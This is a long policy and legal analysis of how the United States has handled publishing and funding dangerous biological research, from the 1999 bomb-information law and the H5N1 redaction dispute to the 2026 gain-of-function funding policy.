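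Feinstein tried again with a version in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997) that also covered weapons of mass destruction, but negotiators dropped it again. Congress finally passed the rule in 1999, as part of a bill for the relief of one company, Kerr-McGee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), carries up to 20 years in prison. It applies to anyone who distributes the information intending that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way.

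Under the 1995 wording, prosecutors could have argued that the publisher of a popular manual knew some reader would likely misuse it. Under the 1999 law, a publisher without criminal intent is liable only if they know that a particular person plans to misuse it.

Federal law already punishes some distribution of dangerous biological information, because its definition of a weapon of mass destruction includes biological weapons. It is a crime to send instructions for a biological weapon to a person the sender knows is planning an attack, but not to publish a method in a journal without wanting anyone to misuse it or knowing of any reader who will.

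A court case from the same period shows how unusual the facts must be for a publisher to be liable for a book. The families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed its advice. A trial judge ruled for the publisher in 1996, and an appeals court reversed the ruling in 1997. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and no scientific journal would concede anything similar.

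The bomb-making law is better evidence for the legal explanation than most of the biological record, because the Senate clearly wanted a binding rule on information and the final version followed the lawyers' advice. But constitutional doubts only partly explain the delay. Senator Orrin Hatch also worried about how the law would affect explosives manufacturers who teach customers to use their products safely.

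### Testing a one-sentence ban

Suppose Congress, alarmed by the next H5N1 paper, passed this law: "No person may publish a method for making a disease-causing organism more dangerous to people."

A ban on publication would be a prior restraint if scientists needed an agency's permission to publish, or if the Justice Department could get an injunction against a journal. Congress might instead allow only prosecution after publication. That would remove the strongest presumption against the law, but the Justice Department's 1997 analysis suggests that punishing the publication of lawfully obtained facts would still require a very strong government interest and a narrowly tailored law. Such a law could also work only by deterring scientists, since anyone could have copied the method by the time of a trial.

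A ban on publication would restrict papers based on their content. An official would have to read each paper to decide whether it described a forbidden method, and a paper on making the same organism less dangerous would be legal.

The government would have a good chance of showing a compelling interest, because a pandemic could kill far more people than a bomb. It would have more trouble connecting the paper to a pandemic, because a method harms nobody until someone with the skill, equipment and motive uses it. In 2002 the Supreme Court said that the government may not prohibit speech just because it raises the chance of a crime at some indefinite future time. Judge Warren accepted an indirect harm in 1979, relying on the chance that another country would build a bomb sooner. A judge who followed him would probably accept the danger from a virus paper, but one who took Stewart's word "immediate"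 literally might not.

The law would most likely fail because it is too broad. It covers methods that have been in textbooks for decades, and it could cover a paper warning doctors how a germ becomes resistant to a drug. The government can also reduce the danger in ways that restrict less speech, such as registering laboratories, checking the people who handle select agents, refusing to fund an experiment and prosecuting anyone who helps a terrorist. Its controls on pathogens and funding therefore make a ban on publication harder to defend, because the government would have to explain why they are not enough.

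### The case for a narrower restraint

A careful drafter would write a much narrower ban. It might cover only specific steps that are not already public, for a short list of the most dangerous changes to the most dangerous viruses, and require the government to persuade a judge in each case. Researchers could still publish the rest of the paper, including its conclusions.

Such a law could arguably survive. MTLR suggested in 2012 that a redacted version of the H5N1 research might withstand a First Amendment challenge under the reasoning in the *Progressive* case, because the court there also weighed speech against a threat to life. It added that Congress could strengthen the government's position by legislating, since the justices in 1971 had been reluctant to make law. Biology has no counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act, so a new statute would fill a gap.

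Supporters of narrow restraints can also argue that the wartime exception is out of date. Hughes wrote about troopships in 1931, when an enemy needed an army to kill large numbers of people. In 2018 a Canadian team published a description of how it had built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from commercially available materials. An American drug company had paid for the work, so US grant conditions would not have applied. If someone were about to publish a similar paper on smallpox itself, a judge might reasonably think its laboratory details were at least as dangerous as a ship's sailing date.

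But the comparison with the hydrogen bomb has weaknesses. Warren could see no reason why the public needed the technical details of a bomb. Many influenza researchers said they needed to know which mutations let H5N1 spread through the air so they could watch for them in wild viruses. Some of the details that would help an attacker would also help detect a natural outbreak, so a judge could not protect the public simply by removing them.

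A restraint on publication also has to be effective. One of the two H5N1 teams was based in the Netherlands, and MTLR conceded that redaction in the United States would be pointless if journals abroad published the data. The *Progressive* order failed even though it involved only one country and a secret the government had guarded for more than twenty years. Biologists habitually share early results, so their secrets would be even harder to keep.

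No court has ruled on a ban on publishing biology research. A broad ban would very probably fail in court. A ban limited to unpublished details of an exceptionally dangerous experiment might survive, but it would cover very few papers.

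## How scientists and journals kept the decision to publish

In the ten years after the anthrax letters, federal officials considered reviewing manuscripts before publication. Twice they asked journals to hold back all or part of a paper, and both times the editors made the final decision.

### The threat of federal review

In July 2002 Eckard Wimmer's laboratory at the State University of New York reported that it had built working poliovirus from genetic material ordered by mail. Shea (2003), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, describes the reaction in Congress. Representative Dave Weldon introduced a resolution asking the House to criticize the publication, urge journals to adopt ethical standards, and call on the executive branch to review its rules on classifying and publishing federally funded research. The resolution was sent to three committees and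 did not advance beyond them, and it would have had no legal force even if the House had passed it.

The Defense Department had already gone further in March 2002, when it circulated a draft regulation that would have let it review the results of any research it paid for before publication, including basic research at universities. Laboratories would also have needed a plan to protect sensitive information, as weapons programs already did. University scientists and some of the department's own staff objected that almost any research the Pentagon pays for might affect a weapon one day, so officials could end up treating all of it as sensitive. Some warned that scientists could face criminal charges for publishing unclassified work. The draft also conflicted with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), President Reagan's 1985 policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted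 unless officials classify it. The department withdrew the draft.

This episode is good evidence for the political explanation, because officials wrote a rule and dropped it after scientists objected. But the rule would have covered only research the department funded, and a presidential directive supported the scientists' position. Shea mentions no First Amendment objection to the rule.

The White House's intentions were less clear. Also in March 2002, the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, told agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information, a term he did not define. In October the White House science adviser, John Marburger, told a House committee that the administration was not planning to review federally funded papers before publication. Congress then passed the Homeland Security Act, which required the president to set procedures for safeguarding sensitive but unclassified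 homeland security information. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, did not say until April 2003 that he had no plans to apply such rules to federally funded research. Journal editors had to write their own policy the winter before, without knowing what the government would do.

### The editors' statement of 2003

Some of the pressure on journals came from their own authors. Several scientists had asked the American Society for Microbiology, which published 11 journals, to let them leave out details that terrorists might use. The society insisted that every paper contain enough information for others to repeat the experiment. In July 2002 its president, Ronald Atlas, asked the National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers together to discuss a common policy, as The Scientist reported in *Bioterrorism papers under scrutiny*.

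The Academy held a workshop on January 9, 2003, and a group of editors, scientists and officials met the next day. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (2005), a talk he gave as editor of *Nature*, Philip Campbell recalled that people from the FBI, the CIA and the White House science office took part. He said they wanted scientists to regulate themselves and were not yet asking for tighter restrictions, but the possibility that Congress would act "loomed large." Wimmer told the *New York Times* that scientists had been warned that the government might misunderstand their work and "put the screws on." Hagmann, in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research*, reported that some people saw the editors' response as an attempt to pre-empt regulation.

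In February 2003, *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* published the Journal Editors and Authors Group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*. Its 32 signatories included the editors of those journals, officials from the White House science office and the Department of Energy, and two scientists, Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, whose papers had helped start the argument over publication. They wrote that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, and that such a paper "should be modified, or not be published." Nearly all agreed that some information was too dangerous to print, although they could not define it.

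The signatories also promised to publish papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work. The two promises conflict whenever the method is the dangerous part of a paper, and the statement left each editor to resolve this. Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist at Stanford, thought editors were unfit to do so, and said he could not make such a judgment himself after 50 years of studying microbes. In *"Statement on scientific publication and security" fails to provide necessary guidelines*, Falkow (2003) criticized the editors for giving reviewers so little guidance.

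The editors acted only partly to head off binding rules. They seem to have feared what Congress might do after another alarming paper, but Shea's account of Congress in this period includes no bill that would have restricted journals, and the Pentagon had already withdrawn its draft. The arrangement also suited officials. In April 2003 Charles McQueary, who ran science and technology at the new Department of Homeland Security, reportedly said that scientists and publishers should set the standard for themselves.

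### What the editors' screening caught

Very few papers worried editors. Hagmann reported that *PNAS* flagged 20 manuscripts over two months, less than 1 percent of those it received, and published all of them without changes. The American Society for Microbiology received 14,000 manuscripts in 2001 and 2002. Two raised concern, and the society published both with minor changes.

Campbell reported in June 2005 that the society had put more than 500 manuscripts on select agents through a special review and withheld none. *PNAS* had handled more than 100 papers involving the germs that the government considered most dangerous in a terrorist's hands, and had not refused, delayed or modified any on security grounds until a dispute that spring. The *Nature* journals had sent several papers to security advisers, whose advice had not changed any decision.

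The figures could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors were too lenient. The figures also leave out scientists who decided not to submit worrying results.

The system had gaps. *Nature* kept its security advisers anonymous, and Campbell acknowledged that critics found the process secretive and unaccountable. If the journal rejected a paper as too dangerous, it would not normally alert anyone, so the author could submit it to another journal whose editors were unaware of the problem. The agreement also had little reach abroad and did not include foreign-language journals.

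### A board that could only advise

In 2004 the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chairman, the MIT biologist Gerald Fink. He had signed the editors' statement the year before. According to Tu, in *Between Publishing and Perishing*, the committee thought mandatory controls on sensitive life-science research were impractical and wanted journals to identify problem papers voluntarily. It also wanted the government to keep NSDD-189, and warned that a "sensitive but unclassified" category would discourage talented scientists from working on biodefense.

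The committee also inspired the NSABB, which HHS set up in March 2004. The board's members were experts in fields such as biology, law and security. Officials from the agencies that fund life-science research sat with them but could not vote. The board advised the HHS secretary and gave guidance to scientists. NIH managed the board and also paid for much of the research the board might review.

HHS learned how little it could do about an unwelcome paper just before the board first met. Lawrence Wein of Stanford University and a graduate student, Yifan Liu, had modeled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the milk supply. Wein said he had briefed senior officials at HHS and the Department of Homeland Security the previous fall and, when he heard nothing more, assumed they had no objection. According to Campbell, HHS had advised against publication, but Wein denied receiving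 any reply.

*PNAS* accepted the paper in April 2005 and planned to publish it in late May. HHS contacted the Academy after hearing from a reporter, and the journal delayed publication. Bruce Alberts, then the Academy's president, wrote in *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005) that HHS sent him a letter on May 27, officials met with the Academy on June 7, and the Academy's governing council then decided to publish. The paper appeared on June 28. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reported that the journal had made no substantive changes. An HHS spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (*Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*) that the department still opposed publication but could not block unclassified data.

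Alberts argued that anyone could find the paper's useful details online, and that publishing such analysis would help the country defend itself. Elisa Harris, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, concluded that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines. *PNAS* had followed its own procedure for sensitive papers, and its reviewers had approved the paper. HHS judged the risk differently but had no vote under that procedure.

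The NSABB conducted its first review later that year, after scientists had recreated the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The board unanimously recommended publishing the research in full. In 2007 it proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, which the government had not put into effect when the H5N1 papers arrived.

### The request to redact the H5N1 papers

NIH had funded both teams that made H5N1 spread between ferrets, but it did not learn how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted their manuscripts. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his paper to *Nature* in Britain, and Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science* in the United States. Fouchier had already described his results at a scientific conference in September 2011 and discussed them with journalists.

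The NSABB reviewed the manuscripts that fall and decided that full publication would do more harm than good. It wanted the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked for more explanation of the safety precautions and the expected public health benefits. Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*, which carries a statement from *Science*, reports that the board made its request verbally on November 30 and in writing the next day. HHS adopted the recommendation, and NIH announced it on December 20 in *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

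The journals responded cautiously at first but suggested they might agree, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). *Should the New Flu Stay Secret or Does Secrecy Kill* (Zimmer, 2011) noted a report that the scientists had decided to remove the contested parts. Both journals voluntarily held the papers, so for a few weeks the government's request seemed to be working without legal force.

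The board wanted to restrict the papers without classifying them, which federal policy did not provide for. Tu points out that under NSDD-189 the government should either have classified them or left them alone. The HHS secretary had held the power to classify information since December 2001, but HHS asked the journals to redact the papers instead. It therefore had to rely on the journals' cooperation and invent a way to handle the redacted details.

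In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and dozens of other influenza researchers agreed to pause their experiments on making H5N1 more transmissible, to give governments time to discuss the issue. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. HHS said that government agencies that conducted or funded such work would observe it too. The moratorium did not affect the two manuscripts, because those experiments were already finished, but it shows that the scientists were willing to limit their own research temporarily.

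### The search for vetted readers

The NSABB had recommended redaction on the understanding that the government would find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. A workshop at the Monterey Institute had proposed a form of this in August 2002, with sensitive data on password-protected websites and fines for anyone who passed the data on. In 2005 Campbell raised some of the practical questions that HHS would face in 2012, and also asked who would pay to maintain the archive.

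Letting the United States decide who could read influenza research also risked the supply of virus samples, because countries that had provided them might stop. Scientists who track the virus depend on samples from countries where people and poultry catch it, and a 2011 agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, linked access to those samples with a share in the benefits of the research. The World Health Organization (WHO) voiced concern about the possible loss of samples ten days after NIH's announcement, according to the list of official statements in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

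In February 2012 WHO convened a small group of influenza and public health experts that, according to Tu, included prominent virologists and one bioethicist. The group thought the benefits of publication outweighed the risks and recommended publishing both papers in full after a campaign to explain the research to the public. It also discussed sharing redacted details with selected readers but concluded that international agreements and national laws would make this difficult. HHS said it stood by the December recommendation but would consider the group's views.

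The Congressional Research Service suggested that the US select agent program, which already vetted thousands of people for access to dangerous pathogens, could be a model for vetting readers. But inspectors can visit the registered laboratories where cleared scientists handle plague bacteria, whereas a scientist cleared to read a paper can forward it to anyone. Tu also doubted that vetting would exclude the right people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He had spent decades researching anthrax in government laboratories and would have had a strong claim to read the latest research.

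HHS gave up on the plan to share the redacted details with vaccine researchers. Redaction would then have kept the details from those researchers as well as from terrorists, so the case for it became much weaker.

### The reversal

At the end of February HHS asked the NSABB to meet again, and NIH asked both scientists for revised manuscripts. The board met on March 29 and 30, and the government released a new policy on funding risky research on the first day. The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's revised paper.

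The board said it had changed its mind because of new information in the manuscripts, unpublished data on the spread of the disease, and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the results posed no immediate threat to public health or national security and might help health officials watch for a pandemic. Members also considered how withholding the papers would affect pandemic preparedness and international relations, but the board did not say how much each factor mattered. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it changed its mind because the evidence of danger had weakened or because secrecy now seemed too harmful.

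The two papers may have divided the board because they described different viruses. Kawaoka had put a modified part of H5N1 into the milder 2009 pandemic strain. The resulting virus did not kill ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier had altered H5N1 itself, though his team found the new virus spread less easily than seasonal flu.

Michael Osterholm, an infectious disease specialist who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote to NIH in April that a flawed process had produced a flawed decision. According to Tu, a board member complained that NIH had chosen speakers and briefings that favored publication. NIH replied to Osterholm's criticisms in writing. NIH had funded the experiments and was also managing their review.

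Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, vice chairman of the House science committee, told the White House that its handling of the papers had been "ad hoc, delayed, and inadequate." John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, answered that the government had never needed a system for restricting such results, because the NSABB had never before recommended holding any back.

HHS accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, after commissioning its own assessment of the risks and benefits. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted him the export license it required.

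*Nature*'s editors, who had decided not to consider redacted papers again, also ruled out limiting details to selected readers. They had delayed Kawaoka's paper while the NSABB and WHO deliberated, but said they were not bound by either body's advice. The editors of *Science* supported an international system for sharing details too dangerous to publish openly. Alberts, the journal's editor at the time, had defended publication of the milk paper in 2005.

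In the H5N1 dispute, the government withdrew its request before any journal refused it, so it is unknown how HHS would have responded to a refusal. The milk paper is a better example of editors overruling the government. Scientists' objections in 2012 mattered mainly because they helped persuade officials and the board to reconsider. Tu worried that researchers and journals had accepted the first recommendation so readily because NIH controls so much life-science research funding.

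### Why scientists opposed restriction

Scientists gave several reasons for publishing in full, and some are much stronger than others.

One argument for publishing methods in full was replication. Atlas told Congress in 2002 that leaving out methods would undermine the scientific process, because other laboratories could not check the work and errors would persist. This applies to almost any paper, dangerous or not. It supports letting some qualified laboratories see the methods, as the NSABB later wanted to arrange, but it does not show that everyone must see them.

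The argument that health officials needed the details rested on five genetic changes that, according to Fouchier's team, were enough to let the virus spread between ferrets. Scientists had already found each change separately in wild viruses, and some experts thought that finding all five in one wild strain could give early warning of a pandemic. Others doubted that surveillance was good enough, or feared that officials searching for those five would miss other dangerous changes. Kawaoka thought it more important to watch for the traits that the changes produce than for a fixed list of changes, which would make publishing the exact list less urgent.

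The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued that restricted access would hold back research because unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem often do the best experiments. This is a good objection to a vetted list, which would favor people with established reputations. The harm to science from such a list is hard to estimate because nobody can identify which excluded researchers would have made discoveries.

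The worry about virus samples was more concrete and seems to have influenced officials. But it was specific to influenza and the 2011 agreement, so it would not have applied to the poliovirus paper in 2002.

Another objection to controlling publication was that many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the results. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University scientist, called such controls "utterly futile," and he also wanted all such research to stop. If a result can't be contained once it exists, the obvious alternative is to decide earlier which experiments to do, so the futility argument for the freedom to publish also supports restricting research.

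Others shared Falkow's distrust of censors. A faculty committee at MIT feared that universities would expose themselves to arbitrary dictates, however well intended. M.R.C. Greenwood, then chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, told Congress that the government should have to go through a clearly defined process to justify blocking a paper. Campbell described unease among scientists abroad, who wondered whether the US government could make its medical library remove controversial papers from PubMed, the database researchers worldwide use to find studies.

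### The case for redaction

Many who favored redaction were scientists who had supported openness in the past. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, had said in 2002 that investigators were able to develop their system for analyzing the anthrax letters only because other scientists had published the anthrax genome. But he thought H5N1 was different. In *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, he told Scientific American that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous."

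His concern was reasonable. By early 2013 WHO had confirmed 615 human cases of H5N1, 364 of them fatal. The true death rate may be lower if mild cases went unreported, but even a much less deadly virus could kill millions if it spread easily. A published method could also help people who lacked the skill to work it out. The board's critics replied that repeating the experiments would still take considerable expertise. The need for expertise reduces the danger, but by less as the techniques become easier.

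Redaction would also have left the public with the most important finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. A health ministry deciding whether to buy more vaccine needs to know that, but it doesn't need the methods. The scientists who needed the details were a much smaller group, and the board had proposed a way to reach them. HHS's failure to build such a system is a stronger objection to that particular request than to redaction in general.

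A later case shows that redaction can work. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby. Arnon asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the findings without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the editors agreed. CIDRAP reported that other vetted researchers received the strain under the select agent rules and could test the findings without making the sequence public. Their work suggested that the toxin was less dangerous than Arnon's team had thought. Keim praised the journal's solution. Fouchier suggested to Scientific American that the team could instead have waited to publish until an antitoxin was available.

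Two of the problems that defeated redaction in 2012 did not arise in Arnon's case. Arnon wanted the details withheld, and the government already had a system for deciding who could receive the bacteria. The California department first told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the omission. Its director later corrected this and said they had not, according to GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014).

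## How federal funding conditions came to govern risky experiments

HHS had no power over the journals in the H5N1 dispute, but it had funded both experiments through NIH. In late March 2012, as the NSABB reconsidered the two papers, the White House changed the conditions under which federal agencies would fund such work. Most US rules on risky experiments since then have also been conditions on federal funding.

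Biologists were already familiar with funding conditions. In 1975, after a voluntary moratorium on some experiments that joined genes from different organisms, scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed on precautions. NIH based its research rules on that agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it still attaches them to its grants. A university that takes NIH money and does this kind of work must register a biosafety committee with NIH and report serious accidents.

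Agencies can impose a funding condition faster than Congress can pass a law, because they can write it into the next round of grants. They can enforce it by stopping payment, without having to convict anyone.

### The 2012 policy and its remedies

The March 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern covered research on 15 pathogens and toxins, all of them already select agents, that involved any of seven types of experiment, such as making a germ more contagious or helping it resist a vaccine. Such research counted as "of concern" only if officials could reasonably expect someone to misapply its results directly and cause a serious, widespread threat.

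Each agency had to review the research it was already funding, report its findings to the White House within 90 days, and report regularly after that. When a project met the definition, the agency weighed its risks and benefits and drew up a plan with the researcher or her institution to reduce the risk.

Under the policy, the agency could try to reduce the risk by changing the experiment, checking on its progress more often, or agreeing with the researcher in advance on how she would publish the results. It could write these terms into the grant for a new project. For an existing one, it could amend the grant or ask her to follow the terms voluntarily. If these measures did not reduce the risk enough, the agency was to consider asking her to redact her paper, classifying the research, or ending the funding.

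Redaction was still a request, as it had been in 2011, but the request now came from a funder that could end the project, so a scientist might well feel obliged to comply.

NIH's first review covered 381 projects it funded at outside institutions and 404 done by its own scientists. It designated ten of them, all at outside institutions, as dual-use research of concern. Seven used influenza viruses, and the other three used the agents that cause anthrax, plague and botulism. In each case, NIH and the researchers agreed on steps to reduce the risk.

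The ten projects were little more than 1 percent of those reviewed. This may mean dangerous experiments are rare even among scientists who handle the most dangerous germs, which would fit with how few manuscripts had worried journal editors. But NIH was judging projects it had already decided to fund, and the definition was narrow, so the percentage is a better measure of how little the policy disrupted than of how much risk remained.

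The 2012 policy also relied on agencies to spot the danger, which NIH had just failed to do with the H5N1 experiments. HHS responded with a separate framework for deciding whether to fund proposals that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread through the air between mammals. Officials would consider the danger before the experiment, when they could still refuse to fund it.

The White House also gave universities more of the work of oversight, through a policy it proposed in February 2013 and issued on September 24, 2014. NIH (2014) told grantees that their institutions had one year to set up the necessary system. The people closest to the experiments were now responsible for identifying risks, though they also had the most to lose from finding them.

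### From a pause to advance review

A month later, after the accidents at CDC and NIH, the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Under the 2012 policy, officials had looked for ways to let individual projects continue safely, but the pause stopped a whole class of projects until the government decided how to judge them.

That took three years. In January 2017 the White House science office issued guidance on "potential pandemic pathogens", and when HHS adopted its own version that December, NIH lifted the pause. The new framework covered research likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that was both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. NIH now had to refer such proposals to a review group at HHS, its parent department, which advised on whether to fund them and on what terms. The framework did not cover surveillance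 of natural viruses or vaccine development.

The framework had a gap similar to the one in the 2012 policy. The HHS group saw only the projects NIH sent it, so it never reviewed those that NIH's staff thought harmless.

The Wuhan case exposed another weakness of funding conditions, which was that NIH could cut off money to a foreign laboratory but could not make it open its files. NIH's condition that the Wuhan Institute of Virology report fast-growing engineered viruses was useful only if NIH could check that the institute obeyed it. After the pandemic began, the institute refused to cooperate with its American research partner, and investigators could not retrieve its records of NIH-funded work, according to The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that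 NIH had not taken near-term steps to manage the risks of funding research abroad.

In May 2024 the White House combined the separate policies into one. NIH told grantees that it would cover two categories of research, dual-use research of concern and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The first category expanded from 15 agents to all select agents, as well as all pathogens in Risk Group 4, NIH's most dangerous group, and most of those in Risk Group 3, the next most dangerous. The policy gave universities a year to prepare.

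### The 2025 order and the paused projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. In its *Implementation Update* two days later, NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for the research covered by the order.

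On June 18 NIH then announced that it would terminate or suspend already awarded grants for projects that fell under the order. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reported that researchers had until the end of the month to say whether their grants complied. In 2014 the government had only asked existing grantees to stop.

NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects puzzled scientists even more because they studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not work directly with pathogens.

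The 120 days ran out at the start of September 2025. Reason (2025) reported that month that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH seemed to still be funding some risky virus research. For more than ten months, critics of gain-of-function research had no lasting ban, and scientists had no procedure for restarting the projects NIH had paused.

NIH meanwhile changed how it funded research abroad. In May 2025 it barred American universities from using an established method of passing grant money to foreign partners. The Economist, using internal NIH data, found that the agency awarded an average of 2,040 grants a year with foreign components in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and 38 percent fewer in 2025 and 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, said in a 2025 interview that he wanted to put foreign collaborations on a firmer footing "so that a Wuhan situation never happens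 again". But many of the projects affected had nothing to do with pathogens, including one testing a device to deliver drugs into arthritic joints.

### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The policy that finally replaced the 2024 rules bears the date July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. It bars federal agencies from funding research on a biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes:

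- making the agent's effects more harmful
- weakening immunity to it, or making a vaccine against it less effective
- making it resist drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it hardier, more contagious or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

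These are nearly the same as the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. Matching one of those types in 2012 led to a review and perhaps a plan to reduce the risk, but in 2026 a match can make an experiment ineligible for any federal funding.

The ban covers research only if it involves an outcome on the list and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", which means serious damage to something like public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. Making a harmless soil bacterium slightly hardier is therefore unlikely to be covered. Research involves a listed outcome if the researchers seek it, achieve it, or run a substantial risk of achieving it, so the ban can apply to an experiment likely to produce a dangerous virus even if the scientist does not intend that result.

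The U.S. Government also created a wider category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects that experts would generally expect to lead to one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but very unlikely do not count. Agencies may fund these projects only after an independent body has confirmed that they do not belong in the banned category.

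The new policy starts with an experiment's possible consequences rather than the list of germs that was the starting point for the old policies. This matters most for new threats. A virus discovered in the past year would not be on the 2012 list, but a scientist working with it must now ask whether her experiment could make it dangerous. The definition also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one. Some scientists think a ban is premature, while others fear that such an organism could threaten all life on Earth.

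The last item on the list would have ruled out federal funding for some well-known past work. Huxiu notes that a team led by an NIH scientist rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. Under the new policy, a scientist could not get a federal grant to do this for the first time.

The policy bans funding for any life-science work in "countries of concern" or with institutions or individuals of concern outside the United States. Agencies may fund risky research in other countries only after assessing the threat and deciding that the institution can provide adequate oversight.

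### Attestations, reviews and audits

Under the new system, a scientist must decide before she applies for federal money whether her project is or may be dangerous gain-of-function research, and attest to her answer in writing. An official at her institution certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate.

If a researcher thinks her project may qualify, she and a committee at her institution make an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The committee must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. If an agency is considering the proposal, they then prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan might restrict access to the laboratory, tighten cybersecurity or include a warning to journal publishers before submission. Above all, it must include any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming dangerous gain-of-function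 research. The 2026 policy no longer lets a plan allow a risky experiment to go ahead under supervision, as the 2012 policy did.

The agency sends these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics, and the government will publish their names. The panel should make a recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the review is expedited. An agency may request an expedited review for an emergency or a critical national security need if the benefits exceed the risks.

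Bhattacharya argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be marking their own work. This is fair for projects that reach the panel, because in 2012 the agency that had chosen a project also decided whether it was dangerous. The panel is more independent than NIH's staff, but it is still part of the government that pays for the research. The funding agencies set it up, some of its members will be government officials, and it gives the agency a recommendation.

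A scientist who attests that her project raises no concern can avoid the panel. The main check is that the panel may randomly audit up to 25 percent of these negative attestations each year, but it could audit far fewer and still comply. Agencies must also look for research that applicants have failed to identify.

Scientists and institutions that break the rules may lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. Universities may also be held responsible for their researchers' violations, so administrators have a strong reason to question what researchers write on the form.

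Grants and contracts must also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This brings in the False Claims Act, under which someone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times what the government lost. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so a laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false would have a financial reason to report it.

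### When an experiment goes further than planned

Suppose a virologist has an NIH grant to find out why a flu vaccine protects some people poorly. She attested that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, and NIH agreed. Later, her results suggest that a virus in her laboratory has changed so much that the vaccine barely works against it, but still spreads easily between animals.

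Weakening a vaccine is on the list, so she first has to decide whether the virus could cause serious harm to society. If the project only has the potential to produce something that dangerous, she should stop, make an initial analysis with her institution's committee, and tell NIH. If the research may already meet the full definition, she must halt immediately and notify the committee, the institution's designated contact and NIH within 24 hours.

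Scientists normally repeat an experiment that gives a surprising result, because many surprising results are mistakes, but she cannot repeat this one without continuing research she is supposed to have stopped. The word "may" means that she must report before she is sure. If she fails to recognize what she has found, she could lose her funding and face up to five years of ineligibility, so a cautious person in her place would report almost anything.

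If the project meets the definition, federal money cannot pay for more of it. But the policy has no rule about destroying the virus in the researcher's freezer. Whether she may keep it depends on other rules, such as registration requirements if the virus is on the select agent list.

She also has a result that other scientists will want to read, and the policy does not forbid her to publish it. She must describe her precautions, whether the committee reviewed the work, and what NIH required her to do to limit the spread of sensitive information only if a journal advises authors to identify such research in their cover letters.

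A risk mitigation plan could require the researcher to notify the publisher before she submits the paper, but she has no plan because nobody thought her project needed one. She would write one only if she revised the project and asked for it to continue as potential gain-of-function research. The editor is free to publish. The government suggests that journals consider setting up special review procedures for such papers, but they face no penalty if they don't.

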